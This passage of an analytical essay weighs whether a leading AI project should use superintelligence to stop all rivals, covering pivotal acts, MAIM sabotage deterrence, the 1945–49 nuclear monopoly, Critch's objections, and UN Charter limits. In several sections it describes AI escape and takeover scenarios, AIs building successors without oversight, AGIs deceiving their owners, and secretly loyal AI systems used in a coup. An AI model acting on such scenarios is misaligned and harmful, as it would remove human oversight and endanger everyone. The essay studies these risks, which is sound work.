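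Ngo cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do many reasoning tasks but had little tendency to pursue goals. Yudkowsky thought it relied on a huge number of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that just enlarging such models would not produce AGI. By 2026 companies were training language models to carry out long tasks on their own, and some could complete many steps of a simulated attack on a company's network. Reasoning and acting are therefore easier to separate in principle than in the products companies want to sell. A developer can still choose to build systems that only answer questions, but a rival may build systems that act.

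### One act or many improvements

Paul Christiano, who had earlier doubted that one team could outgrow the rest of the world, answered *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity. He also thought dangerous systems might arrive soon, without clear warning, and that the world might respond badly even if everybody accepted the danger. But he did not think preventing such a takeover would require a pivotal act.

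He argued that aligned systems could lower the risk gradually by speeding up alignment research, providing convincing evidence of the danger, and strengthening defences so that an uncontrolled AI had fewer opportunities to grow. No single step would have to be decisive if the steps together reduced the risk faster than new projects increased it.

Commenters on Raemon's post argued similarly. One compared AI to a nuclear power station, where a team of heroic firefighters might prevent one meltdown, but safety comes mostly from many layers of protection that stop small failures from spreading. On this view, looking for a single act replaces a messy problem with a tidier but harder one. Like Brundage, this commenter expected the market to reward safer systems.

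A defender of pivotal acts replied that AGI would destroy the world by default, and that no smooth process was leading from 2022 to a good future. The defender added that general observations about complex systems would not help if AGI was an exception to them. Another participant was unsure that one act had to do everything, but wanted any plan to explain how it would end the acute risk period. This participant said that many proposals sound helpful but would leave the danger in place even if people carried out all of them.

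Much of the disagreement depends on how fast AI develops. A commenter on *Boundaries, Part 2* quotes Eli Tyre, who thought that if AI develops slowly, people might gain safety a little at a time, just as a patient might live long enough for each new treatment to arrive. If it develops very fast, they would need a much more drastic intervention.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose gradual measures halve the rate of catastrophic failures every year. A project could instead attempt a pivotal act after three months, with a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. If the act succeeds, the danger ends. The total chance of catastrophe is then:

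| Initial rate of catastrophic failure | Gradual measures | Pivotal act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a year | 25% | 29% |
| 2 a year | 94% | 55% |

The gradual approach is slightly better than the pivotal act when the initial danger is low and far worse when it is high. But faster AI progress might also speed up the defence. If the defensive measures halved the higher rate every three months instead of every year, the gradual approach would carry a 51% risk, a little less than the pivotal act. These numbers are invented, and Yudkowsky would put the risk of the act much higher with present methods. The example shows that fast progress alone does not make a pivotal act the better choice, because the choice also depends on how quickly the defence improves.

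A member of DeepMind's alignment team thought most of the team considered it unlikely that the world would need a sudden, decisive act by a small group. Some researchers, including Andrew Critch, think planning for such an act is itself harmful.

### What the argument keeps from Bostrom

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both expected that the ability to build superintelligence would spread, and wanted a careful project to have a long enough lead to make its system safe. MIRI's 2017 requirements include "a commitment to the common good", which Bensinger explained as caring about people's immediate welfare as well as the distant future, and being humble enough not to impose every idea that sounded good. This is close to Bostrom's principle, but relies more on the developers' humility and less on ideals that people already share.

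A project that carries out a pivotal act can stop its competitors without their agreement and without giving them anything in return. A joint project of the kind Bostrom described could also carry out the act, since MIRI thought the builder might be anything from a small start-up to a large multinational collaboration.

The argument also doesn't require a permanent singleton, because MIRI wanted humanity to decide its long-term future after the acute risk period. For that to happen, the project would have to give up its advantage, or other people would have to be able to take it away.

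By 2024 MIRI itself preferred a different approach. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* names worldwide coordination to prevent anyone from creating powerful AGI as the leading answer. MIRI later drafted a treaty for this purpose.

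## Could a leading project stop every rival?

A project that set out to stop its rivals would have to find every serious attempt to build superintelligence and stop each one before it caught up. It would also have to watch for new attempts and prevent them for as long as anyone could build an uncontrolled superintelligence.

### Finding, stopping and keeping watch

Rivals are easiest to find while AI needs enormous computers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, are less confident that this will last, because developers may learn to spread training across many sites or conceal it. Even after finding a rival's data centre, the project would need spies or the rival's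 cooperation to work out how capable the AI inside is.

A government can order a company inside its borders to shut down, but a company can't order its competitors to do so. If a foreign project refuses to stop, the only options left are sabotage and open force, and sabotage may only slow the project down. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) observes that developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached.

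Delays can still add up. Suppose a rival needs seven more months, and each attack sets it back by four. If the leader attacks immediately and then every six months, the rival finishes after 23 months. If the leader can attack every four months, the rival never finishes. But the rival will repair its weaknesses after each attack, so later attacks will probably do less damage.

Rivals with nuclear weapons are the hardest to stop by force. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every weapon in a large arsenal and thinks an attempt might leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation.

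Keeping new projects from starting requires permanent monitoring, which must become more thorough as better algorithms let developers do the same work on smaller computers. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd considered having a loose coalition of AGIs and their owners watch everyone. He mentioned a suggestion that encryption might protect privacy under such a system, but did not know whether this was possible.

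Small chances of failure in each task add up. Suppose there are six rivals, and the project has a 95% chance of finding each one and a 90% chance of stopping each one it finds. Its chance of stopping all six is about 39%. If it also has a 3% chance each year of missing a new project, its chance of stopping all six and missing no new project in ten years is about 29%. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats every attempt as independent. An AI that can stop one rival might well be able to stop them all, which would make complete success more likely.

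The project also has to check that its own system is safe before relying on it. If that takes three months, finding the rivals takes two and stopping them takes one, the project needs six months. That fits within a seven-month lead over Chinese developers, but an American competitor a few weeks behind would catch up during the safety checks. A government could save time by searching in advance and ordering domestic companies to stop, but a private company working alone would have to act against its domestic competitors almost immediately.

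### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States once had a much longer lead in a weapon that seemed decisive. It tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, just over four years later.

Several prominent people wanted to use the monopoly to prevent a Soviet bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country except a firm ally build atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued after the war that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. He thought Moscow would probably give way, though he later acknowledged that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out. Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition,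 said in 1948 that the West should press for a settlement while it alone had the bomb.

The American government never issued such an ultimatum. It had only 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, and it knew little about where Soviet scientists were working on theirs. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry but would not by itself force a surrender. Soviet troops could still have advanced into Western Europe. The United States had also sent most of its army home, and many Americans would have found an unprovoked attack on a recent ally abhorrent.

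American officials also thought they had more time. In mid-1949 the CIA considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. It learned of the August test when an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from it. Spies had helped shorten the lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given Soviet agents details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was nearly a copy of it.

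A leading AI project could easily repeat these mistakes. It might overestimate its lead, lose part of that lead to theft, and be unable to locate its rivals despite its powerful technology. Its leaders might also hesitate until the opportunity had passed. The United States had about seven times as long to act as today's American lead over Chinese developers would allow, and it had essentially one hostile rival to stop.

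Some differences from the American nuclear monopoly favour the project. Unlike an atomic bomb, a superintelligence might be able to look for hidden laboratories and design a better version of itself. The leader would also have a stronger reason to stop its rivals. The United States could live with a Soviet bomb because Soviet leaders controlled it and did not want to die in a nuclear war, but an uncontrolled superintelligence might give people no chance to adjust. However, Russia and China could now use nuclear weapons to retaliate against an American attack, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1947.

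### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Rival states may not wait for the leader to finish. This is the main argument of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). If one state alone controlled a superintelligence, it could dominate the others, and if it lost control, the superintelligence might destroy them. Other states therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that seeks a monopoly for its own safety may provoke the attack it fears.

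The three authors call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They hope that states expecting sabotage will give up the attempt. A state trying to stop a rival would begin with spying and covert disruption, and could move on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres, with wider hostilities as the last resort. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. In MAIM, the sabotage comes before the rival has its weapon, so the saboteurs do not need forces that can survive a first strike, and the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out.

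Critics doubt that states could detect a bid for superintelligence in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes, and the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it. MIRI found the proposal circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win the right to inspect one another's projects, but without inspections they do not know when to carry out the threat.

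Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt their proposal. They add that most laboratories have lax security and that intelligence agencies already have strong reasons to spy on them. This is a convincing argument that agencies could steal documents, but the documents may not settle the question. Even METR could not determine how much AI had sped up progress at Anthropic, although the company gave it access to internal data. A foreign agency would usually have less information.

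The critics also ask what would trigger an attack. A missile launch is a distinct event, whereas a laboratory can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. The defenders' clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs develop the next generation without human help. MIRI considers this far too late, since the same system may be writing ordinary software one week and improving itself the next, and a recursion might take only days or weeks. MIRI would instead draw the line at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train a frontier model, which other states could detect more easily. This earlier line would also delay many harmless uses of AI.

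Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also think a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Talks between governments or small, early acts of sabotage could make the limits clearer. Sabotage is risky, because the target has to understand it as a warning and not as the start of a war.

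Even a clear threat may not be enough. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, objected that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a project costs *C*, success is worth *V*, and sabotage works with probability *s*. If sabotage destroys only the project, trying is worthwhile as long as

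(1 − s)V > C

If success is worth 100 times the cost, sabotage has to work more than 99% of the time to deter a state that doesn't mind risk. MIRI allows that more cautious states would give up sooner, but expects that a threat strong enough to stop a determined state would have to include attacks on other things that state values. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage is still useful when it fails to deter, because it pushes rivals towards less dangerous methods and makes them spend money on protection. They also doubt that any state would carry on against a robust response whatever the consequences.

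Sabotage could also lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of attacking an American data centre. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that pursuing total dominance is the coercive act and that disrupting it is self-defence. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a state under attack is unlikely to accept that its attacker is acting in self-defence.

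Researchers also disagree about how well states should protect their AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes alone. But Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend more resilience as a way to deter conflict. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A single project needs strong security to keep its lead, but that security may convince a rival that only missiles could stop it.

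Delaney later put numbers on the argument. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These estimates are one analyst's judgement. The single-project plan can also fail without the whole sequence happening. A six-month delay would use up most of a seven-month lead, and if the United States refused to back down, war might follow.

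### Gradual progress or a sudden gap

Stopping every rival is harder for the leader if AI improves gradually. Herd argued in his 2024 essay that the first AGIs in a fairly slow takeoff could not build anything like Yudkowsky's chip-melting machines. They would instead have to break into rivals' software and then help people monitor the world for new projects. Such an attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war. He thought governments would be more willing than private developers to try, but also more likely to start a war.

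Wildeford and Delaney similarly argue that if capabilities rise without a sudden jump, no country may ever be far enough ahead to dominate, and a country that falls behind could steal the leader's model. A gradual takeoff would also reduce the incentive for sabotage, since China would have little reason to risk war over an American lead it expects to close.

The defenders answer that automated research could turn a small lead into a large one. Hendrycks and Khoja cite Altman's suggestion that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. At the slower rate, a project seven months ahead would complete nearly six years' worth of research before its rival began to speed up.

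Whether rivals would let such a gap open depends on how fast it opens. Delaney thinks China might notice too late if the takeoff were very fast, and that the United States might never gain a decisive advantage if it were very slow. At speeds in between, over months or years, the lead could become dangerous while China still had time to respond. Unless the takeoff is too fast for other states to notice in time, a project that needs a large lead may therefore get one only when those states are likely to attack it.

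Automated research could also lead the project to build the uncontrolled superintelligence that the plan is meant to prevent. During a recursion, AIs would design their successors with very little human oversight, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider this a likely way for developers to lose control. Slowing down to check each generation would be safer, but it would leave the project with a smaller lead over its rivals, which might not be enough to stop them.

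### Pressure inside the winning project

Even if the project overcomes all these difficulties and no rival remains, its members might not have as long as they need to decide what to do next. In *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time* (2024), Thomas Cederborg argued that a struggle for control inside the project could create a new deadline.

His example begins with very favourable assumptions. A group of people who have enhanced their own intelligence build a limited AI that permanently removes the danger from competing projects. It copies the group into computers, where they can think for as long as they like, and it keeps them calm and sane. A majority of the group can vote to launch a sovereign AI, which would act on its own goals, or to take away the vote of any member whose enhancement has gone wrong. The limited AI guarantees that a sovereign will have exactly the goals the group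 chooses. The group plans to study the leading proposal for those goals carefully before launching anything.

Then the most recently enhanced members realise that the process has changed their values. If the others find out, they may vote to exclude them. This gives the newest members a reason to push for a launch while they can still influence the details, even though nobody has examined the proposal properly. They are also the most capable members and may be very persuasive. They could correctly argue that waiting is dangerous because the next enhancement might change someone's values without anyone noticing.

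Cederborg argues that people clever enough to build the limited AI could still miss a serious flaw in the proposal, because giving an AI a chosen goal and finding out what is wrong with that goal are different skills. He compares them to landing a person on the moon and predicting how the moon programme will change society. His evidence is a version of "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. This version gave extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and the most influence to those who want to hurt everyone else as much as possible. Nobody noticed this problem for years, even though the proposal was fairly prominent.

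The same pressure can arise among ordinary voters. In Cederborg's second example, the public controls the limited AI and needs a two-thirds majority to launch a sovereign. The majority has enough votes, but a minority with different values is growing. If support stands at 70% and falls by one percentage point a year, the majority has a little over three years before it loses the power to launch. It may prefer a hasty launch to letting the other side decide.

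One commenter objected that an act must, by definition, buy plenty of time to be pivotal. Another answered with Arbital's example of copied researchers, which counts as pivotal even though the researchers might still fail to solve alignment. Cederborg's main point, that a project can still have reasons to hurry after removing its competitors, does not depend on the definition.

Cederborg admits that each detail makes his first scenario less likely. He offers it as a counterexample to the belief that people can safely put off studying an AI's goals until the rivals are gone. One plausible case is enough to counter that belief, but it does not show how often a winning project would rush. The project's members could weaken the incentive to launch early by agreeing on a minimum waiting period that no majority could shorten. They would have to agree on it before they knew who would benefit, and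 the limited AI would have to enforce it against the people in charge.

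## Would a project have the right to stop its rivals?

A project that could stop every rival might still have no right to do it. Critics object that most of the people affected would never have agreed to the plan, that the project would use force against people who have done nothing wrong, and that it would afterwards hold power nobody could check. They also argue that planning such an act may do harm long before anyone carries it out.

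A remedy for one complaint may not help with the others. An elected government has more authority to act than a private laboratory, but it could still end up with unchecked power. A project could also follow Bostrom's common-good principle, which sets a standard for how it uses its power, without asking anyone's permission to take that power.

The complaint about consent applies to the rivals too. As Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn pointed out, anyone who builds superintelligence exposes everybody else to a risk they never accepted. That gives outsiders a reason to stop a reckless project, but it doesn't show that the leading project, which imposes a similar risk, is the right one to do it.

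### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued against institutions that intend to carry out a pivotal act. He had in mind a laboratory that plans to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. He counted methods as force if they violate, or threaten to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication. The AGI might wipe rivals' data, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, or flood the media with campaigns to get the rival projects shut down legally. The laboratory might also demonstrate a powerful weapon and tell its rivals to stop "or else".

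Critch expected the trouble to start with hiring, because the laboratory would need people who accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Those people would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions in good faith. As the staff grew, they would know one another less well, and a new employee who questioned the plan might look like a traitor. Once the laboratory had a powerful system, the staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or defend themselves.

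Rivals would react too, because people change jobs and talk, so the plan would probably get out. Competitors who expected the winner to control the future and impose its own theory of safety would race harder. They might also fear for their lives, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and hurt them. The race model of Armstrong and his co-authors supports this part of the argument, because a plan to destroy the losers' work would increase the enmity between teams and therefore the risk of disaster.

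Governments would have little reason to tolerate a company that planned to break property laws and cross state borders. A commenter added that people who want to make AI safe need decision-makers' trust, and that advocating pivotal acts makes them less likely to get it.

Critch offered no data for these predictions. He said the successful laboratories did not seem to hold such intentions, so there was no clear case to study. OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of DeepMind, which gives his view some support.

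Critch also attacked the reasoning behind the plan, which he had heard from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

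Critch accepted the first two statements, except that he would say "the world allows" instead of "the group allows". The original wording implies that only the first group can permit or forbid anything. He called it a fallacy to assume that technologists must do everything themselves. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI, and it can show them to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

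He still thought humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, in case an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country built an unsafe one. But he did not want AGI laboratories to plan or build them. Letting an AGI carry out or even design such an attack would add the risk that the AGI was deceiving its owners.

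Yudkowsky replied that getting humanity to develop such a capability sounded obviously impossible. He suggested that Critch first get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous so that scientists can study them. He said such a ban should be vastly simpler to achieve, but nobody had managed to get one.

Critch is right that the conclusion does not follow from the two premises. A defender could repair the argument by adding that nobody else will stop the dangerous projects in time, and the two sides mainly disagree about this premise. Even then, the argument leaves out the harm that the intention to stop rivals causes before the laboratory acts on it, which could make the laboratory less likely to succeed.

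### Pivotal processes and the replies

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch agreed that humanity might need a large change of direction, which he called a pivotal outcome. He wanted it to come from a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each bring about part of the change, instead of one actor bringing about all of it.

Critch's example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters physically shuts down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. One company might design the emitters, while different governments decide whether to install them in their own territory. He thought this would be safer than a single act because it would not have to change the whole world at once. It would also cause less alarm, and no laboratory would have to recruit people willing to attack other companies.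 He acknowledged that the coordination would be very difficult and did not predict that it would succeed.

Yudkowsky had claimed that no AI too weak to be dangerous could stop all the others. Critch agreed, but saw this as a reason why nobody should try to get the whole change from one actor.

Yudkowsky answered that the example sounded peaceful only because it was vague. He asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He thought a system that could do all this looked like a world dictatorship. He said he used the example of burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening any sufficient measure would be.

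Other commenters found practical problems. One thought a non-nuclear pulse weapon would in effect be a missile with a small explosion, so a false alarm would mean firing at somebody. If the emitters were in the United States and the suspected AI was in China, the process would run into the same problems as an act. Another commenter said that imprecise detectors would either shut down harmless computers or miss rogue AIs. Precise ones would require the designers either to solve a very hard problem permanently or to keep sending software updates, which a rogue AI could corrupt.

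Bensinger, from MIRI, welcomed the discussion of processes but did not want people to rule out acts. A plan with many steps and participants is harder to check for flaws, and committees might slow a careful project that was already behind. He also distinguished two meanings of "safer". When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm bad tests could cause, but he thought the lack of testing caused much more. Similarly, a laboratory that refuses to act may be less likely to cause a disaster itself, while a disaster from somewhere else becomes more likely.

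In a separate discussion, he argued that chips and methods will eventually improve so much that an ordinary person could train a world-destroying AGI on a home computer. He challenged a critic of pivotal acts to name a workable alternative by describing the likeliest way to prevent that or survive it.

The critic expected governments and companies to stay well ahead of individuals, and thought they could contain a home-made AGI by denying it resources and exposing its plans. The critic cited the small number of nuclear-armed states and American limits on chip exports as evidence that governments can act competently. If leading developers could be convinced that safety measures were necessary, governments could support them with chip controls and monitoring. But the critic said dramatic action would be much more acceptable if a single laboratory were about to invent an AGI that could destroy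 the world.

This alternative is workable only if progress is gradual and defenders can contain weaker systems, and Herd and his readers disagreed about the same uncertainty. Critics therefore still need to explain how the acute risk period would end, as Bensinger challenged them to do, but his challenge doesn't show that a pivotal act would end it. His preferred example of a pivotal act was to run fast computer copies of the best researchers, who would watch the world's AGI projects and intervene only where necessary. The critic doubted that anyone could copy human brains before AI became dangerous, because the work would probably require experiments on real brains.

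Neither camp had much confidence in the other's approach. Bensinger estimated that, if humanity does save its future, there is about a 2–5% chance that a process will be how it does so. A commenter who favoured gradual change gave the same range for planned pivotal acts. Bensinger proposed that both sides discuss both options openly, because stigma could leave people unprepared if a pivotal act proved necessary. Open discussion is reasonable for researchers and governments but harder for a leading laboratory, because its rivals might take a study of how to disable them as a plan to do so. Critch warned that even jokes about melting chip factories could frighten people who did not know whether the speaker was serious.

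Another commenter thought a laboratory's initial attitude hardly mattered, because an aligned AGI would talk its owners into or out of the act. But the hiring problems and the race come before there is an AGI to consult. And if the AGI recommended an attack, its owners would have to be sure it was aligned before trusting the advice.

### The power that the winner would hold

If the project succeeds and nobody is hurt, it could still become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note that the research organisation Forethought presented as unfinished work, describes how this could happen to the first project to build AGI.

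If a project's developers can align AGI, they have to decide whom it should obey when its instructions are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board would control a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought suggests that the board might be able to automate over 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The board alone would decide whether to give power back, for instance by publishing the model.

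For this to happen, AI would have to improve very fast for long enough to give one project a huge lead. The project would have to gain that lead without much help from outsiders, who could otherwise withhold something it needed, and before anyone could intervene. No project was in this position in 2026, because leads were short and the leading companies depended on outside factories for their chips. Forethought claims only that the evidence cannot rule out a project reaching it.

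Of the organisations that might run the project, a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can monitor it and take it over. A national project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they got access to the model. A coalition of countries would be harder to restrain, since it would have more military power and might control the whole chip supply chain. Adding members gives more people a say but leaves fewer outsiders able to restrain the project.

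Members of the coalition could also lose control to a few people inside the project. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that outperforms human experts could replace these people, which creates three dangers. Leaders could openly build systems that obey only them. They could build systems that appear to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to the leaders. Or they could keep the best hacking, weapons design and strategic advice for themselves.

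These dangers reinforce one another. In one of Forethought's fictional examples, the United States combines its frontier AI work into a single project in 2030. The project's director gradually replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him, and has them plant a secret loyalty in every later system. No outsider has an AI good enough to detect it. The army eventually adopts these systems, and when the president tries to escalate a conflict, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House. He would not need the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

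Having several projects makes some protections possible. A government can buy military AI from more than one supplier, and auditors can use one developer's model to look for hidden loyalties in another's. A project that eliminated its competitors would remove both protections. Some danger remains even with several projects, because the head of one company or government could still misuse its systems. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and to protect any central project against coups. This advice still allows a single project if uncontrolled AI is the greater danger.

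Another essay compares a single successful AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enough power to dominate the world and corrupts even people who mean well. It treats taking such power as wrong in itself, because every other country, organisation and person would suddenly depend on the owner's goodwill. That would be bad even if the owner were kind, just as slavery is bad even if the master is kind. This resembles the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, on which people are unfree if somebody could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does.

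The essay also suggests why power corrupts. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others of similar power, and someone who no longer depends on anybody loses that reason. An organisation with great power also attracts people who want it for themselves. A large coalition of countries would be better than one company, but it would still need its citizens' agreement, and might not have time to get it if progress were very fast. The essay is deliberately one-sided and allows that a single project may be the best option available. It argues that people who choose one should admit what is wrong with it, because they would then be more likely to look for alternatives and to use their power carefully.

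A writer in the magazine Palladium doubts that any single power could last. The writer argues that minds and governments hold together mainly when they face opposition, so a ruler with no rivals would split into factions and lose sight of its original values. The writer adds that mathematicians have shown that no consistent formal system can fully model its own consequences, and that MIRI looked for a perfectly stable agent for twenty years without finding one. But an institution can survive for centuries without mathematical perfection, and a few years of unchecked power would be enough to do terrible harm. If the writer is right, the single-project plan also has a problem, because a project that breaks into warring factions cannot keep uncontrolled superintelligences from appearing.

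### Self-defence and emergency

The strongest defence of stopping rivals is Bensinger's comparison to putting out a fire. He accepted that it would be odd for a few people to make a decision that affects everyone else so much, but thought this mattered very little compared with everybody dying. A fire department is not a government, he wrote, but it can put out a fire first and get everyone's input later. He limited the argument to preventing something from killing all humans in the near future, so it would not justify taking over the world to cure cancer.

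People already accept this kind of reasoning in self-defence. A person may use force without permission if it is necessary to prevent a serious wrong, the harm is proportionate to the danger, and nothing gentler would work. The question is whether a leading AI project could meet these conditions.

The rivals' innocence makes stopping them harder to justify but may not rule it out. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an innocent man being thrown down a well onto a person trapped at the bottom, who can survive only by destroying the falling man with a ray gun. Many people think the trapped person may fire. Researchers at a rival laboratory have more control over the danger than the falling man does, because they have chosen to build something that could kill others. But a leading project would be acting on a forecast, whereas the trapped person can see the man coming. In the earlier example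 of ten projects that each carry a 5% risk, on average nine and a half of them would have done no harm if left alone.

Necessity is hard to establish because the leading project has to predict what its rivals will build, whether they will lose control of it, and whether anyone else could contain it. People under pressure can get such predictions badly wrong. Bostrom and colleagues cite the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out because Germany was probably working on a bomb. His disclosure set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

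For an AI project, the error could be worse because the attack might itself cause the catastrophe. Let *q* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody acts, *s* the chance that the act ends the danger, and *r* the chance that the act causes a catastrophe. The act lowers the total risk only if

r + (1 − r)(1 − s)q < q

Suppose the act has a 40% chance of ending the danger. If catastrophe is otherwise 90% likely, the act lowers the total risk as long as its own chance of causing a catastrophe is below about 78%. If catastrophe is otherwise 10% likely, the act's chance of causing one has to be below about 4%. People who disagree about how likely catastrophe is without the act will therefore disagree about the act, even if they agree on everything else.

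Proportionality offers little protection here, since almost any harm looks small next to extinction. Yudkowsky's minimum standard, a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, could be proportionate only if the alternative were close to certain death for everyone. Anyone who believes the alternative is that bad could justify nearly anything, so proportionality has to account for the probability of the danger as well as its size.

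Critch's argument matters most for the requirement that an attack be a last resort. A project that has secretly prepared an attack for years has probably done less than it could to persuade outsiders or seek regulation. In the example above, an act with a 40% chance of success leaves at least 60% of the danger, so peaceful measures that would halve the danger would always be better than an act that made them impossible. The project and everyone else can try such measures before it has a superintelligence, even if, as defenders can reply, a lead of a few weeks would leave no time for them afterwards.

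A project might meet all the conditions in a narrow case. Suppose inspectors confirm that an uncontrolled system is copying itself onto other computers, its owners refuse to act, and cutting power to one building would stop it. Stopping that system would be defensible even without a vote. The single-project plan goes much further by preventing everyone else from building superintelligence for as long as the danger lasts. That requires permanent monitoring and repeated decisions about who is dangerous, which is closer to governing than to self-defence. Even fire departments, which intervene only until a fire is out, work under public law.

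### What the UN Charter allows

The United Nations Charter also limits when a state may use force to stop foreign projects. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

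Many lawyers think a state may also defend itself against an attack that is about to happen. They often cite a case from 1837, when British forces entered American territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, insisted that Britain show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The risk that a foreign laboratory will lose control of a system in six months does not meet that standard.

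The closest precedent also counts against the attacker. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor because it expected Iraq to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter. An attack on an AI project would probably be even harder to justify, since data centres have many ordinary uses and nobody knows exactly when a system becomes dangerous.

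Sabotaging a rival project by cyberattack would also raise legal problems. Many governments hold that a cyberattack counts as force if its effects resemble those of a physical attack, so burning out a data centre remotely would probably count. Deleting a model might not, but it could still violate the target state's sovereignty. The law is less clear if an uncontrolled AI is already attacking people abroad. Some states, including the United States, claim a right to use force against armed groups on foreign soil when the local government is unwilling or unable to stop them. A state might apply the same reasoning to an AI that nobody controls, but other governments dispute the doctrine even for armed groups.

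The Security Council could declare a dangerous project a threat to peace and authorise sanctions or force. But as Bostrom and colleagues note, any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision. They include the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies. The Council could therefore act against a project in a smaller state with no powerful protector, but it could hardly act against the rivals most likely to build a superintelligence first.

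A state might instead plead necessity. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this defence in 2001. It covers an otherwise illegal act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. But it cannot excuse aggression, and a state that helped to create the danger cannot use it. A government that had spent years racing towards superintelligence would have trouble showing that it had not contributed to the danger.

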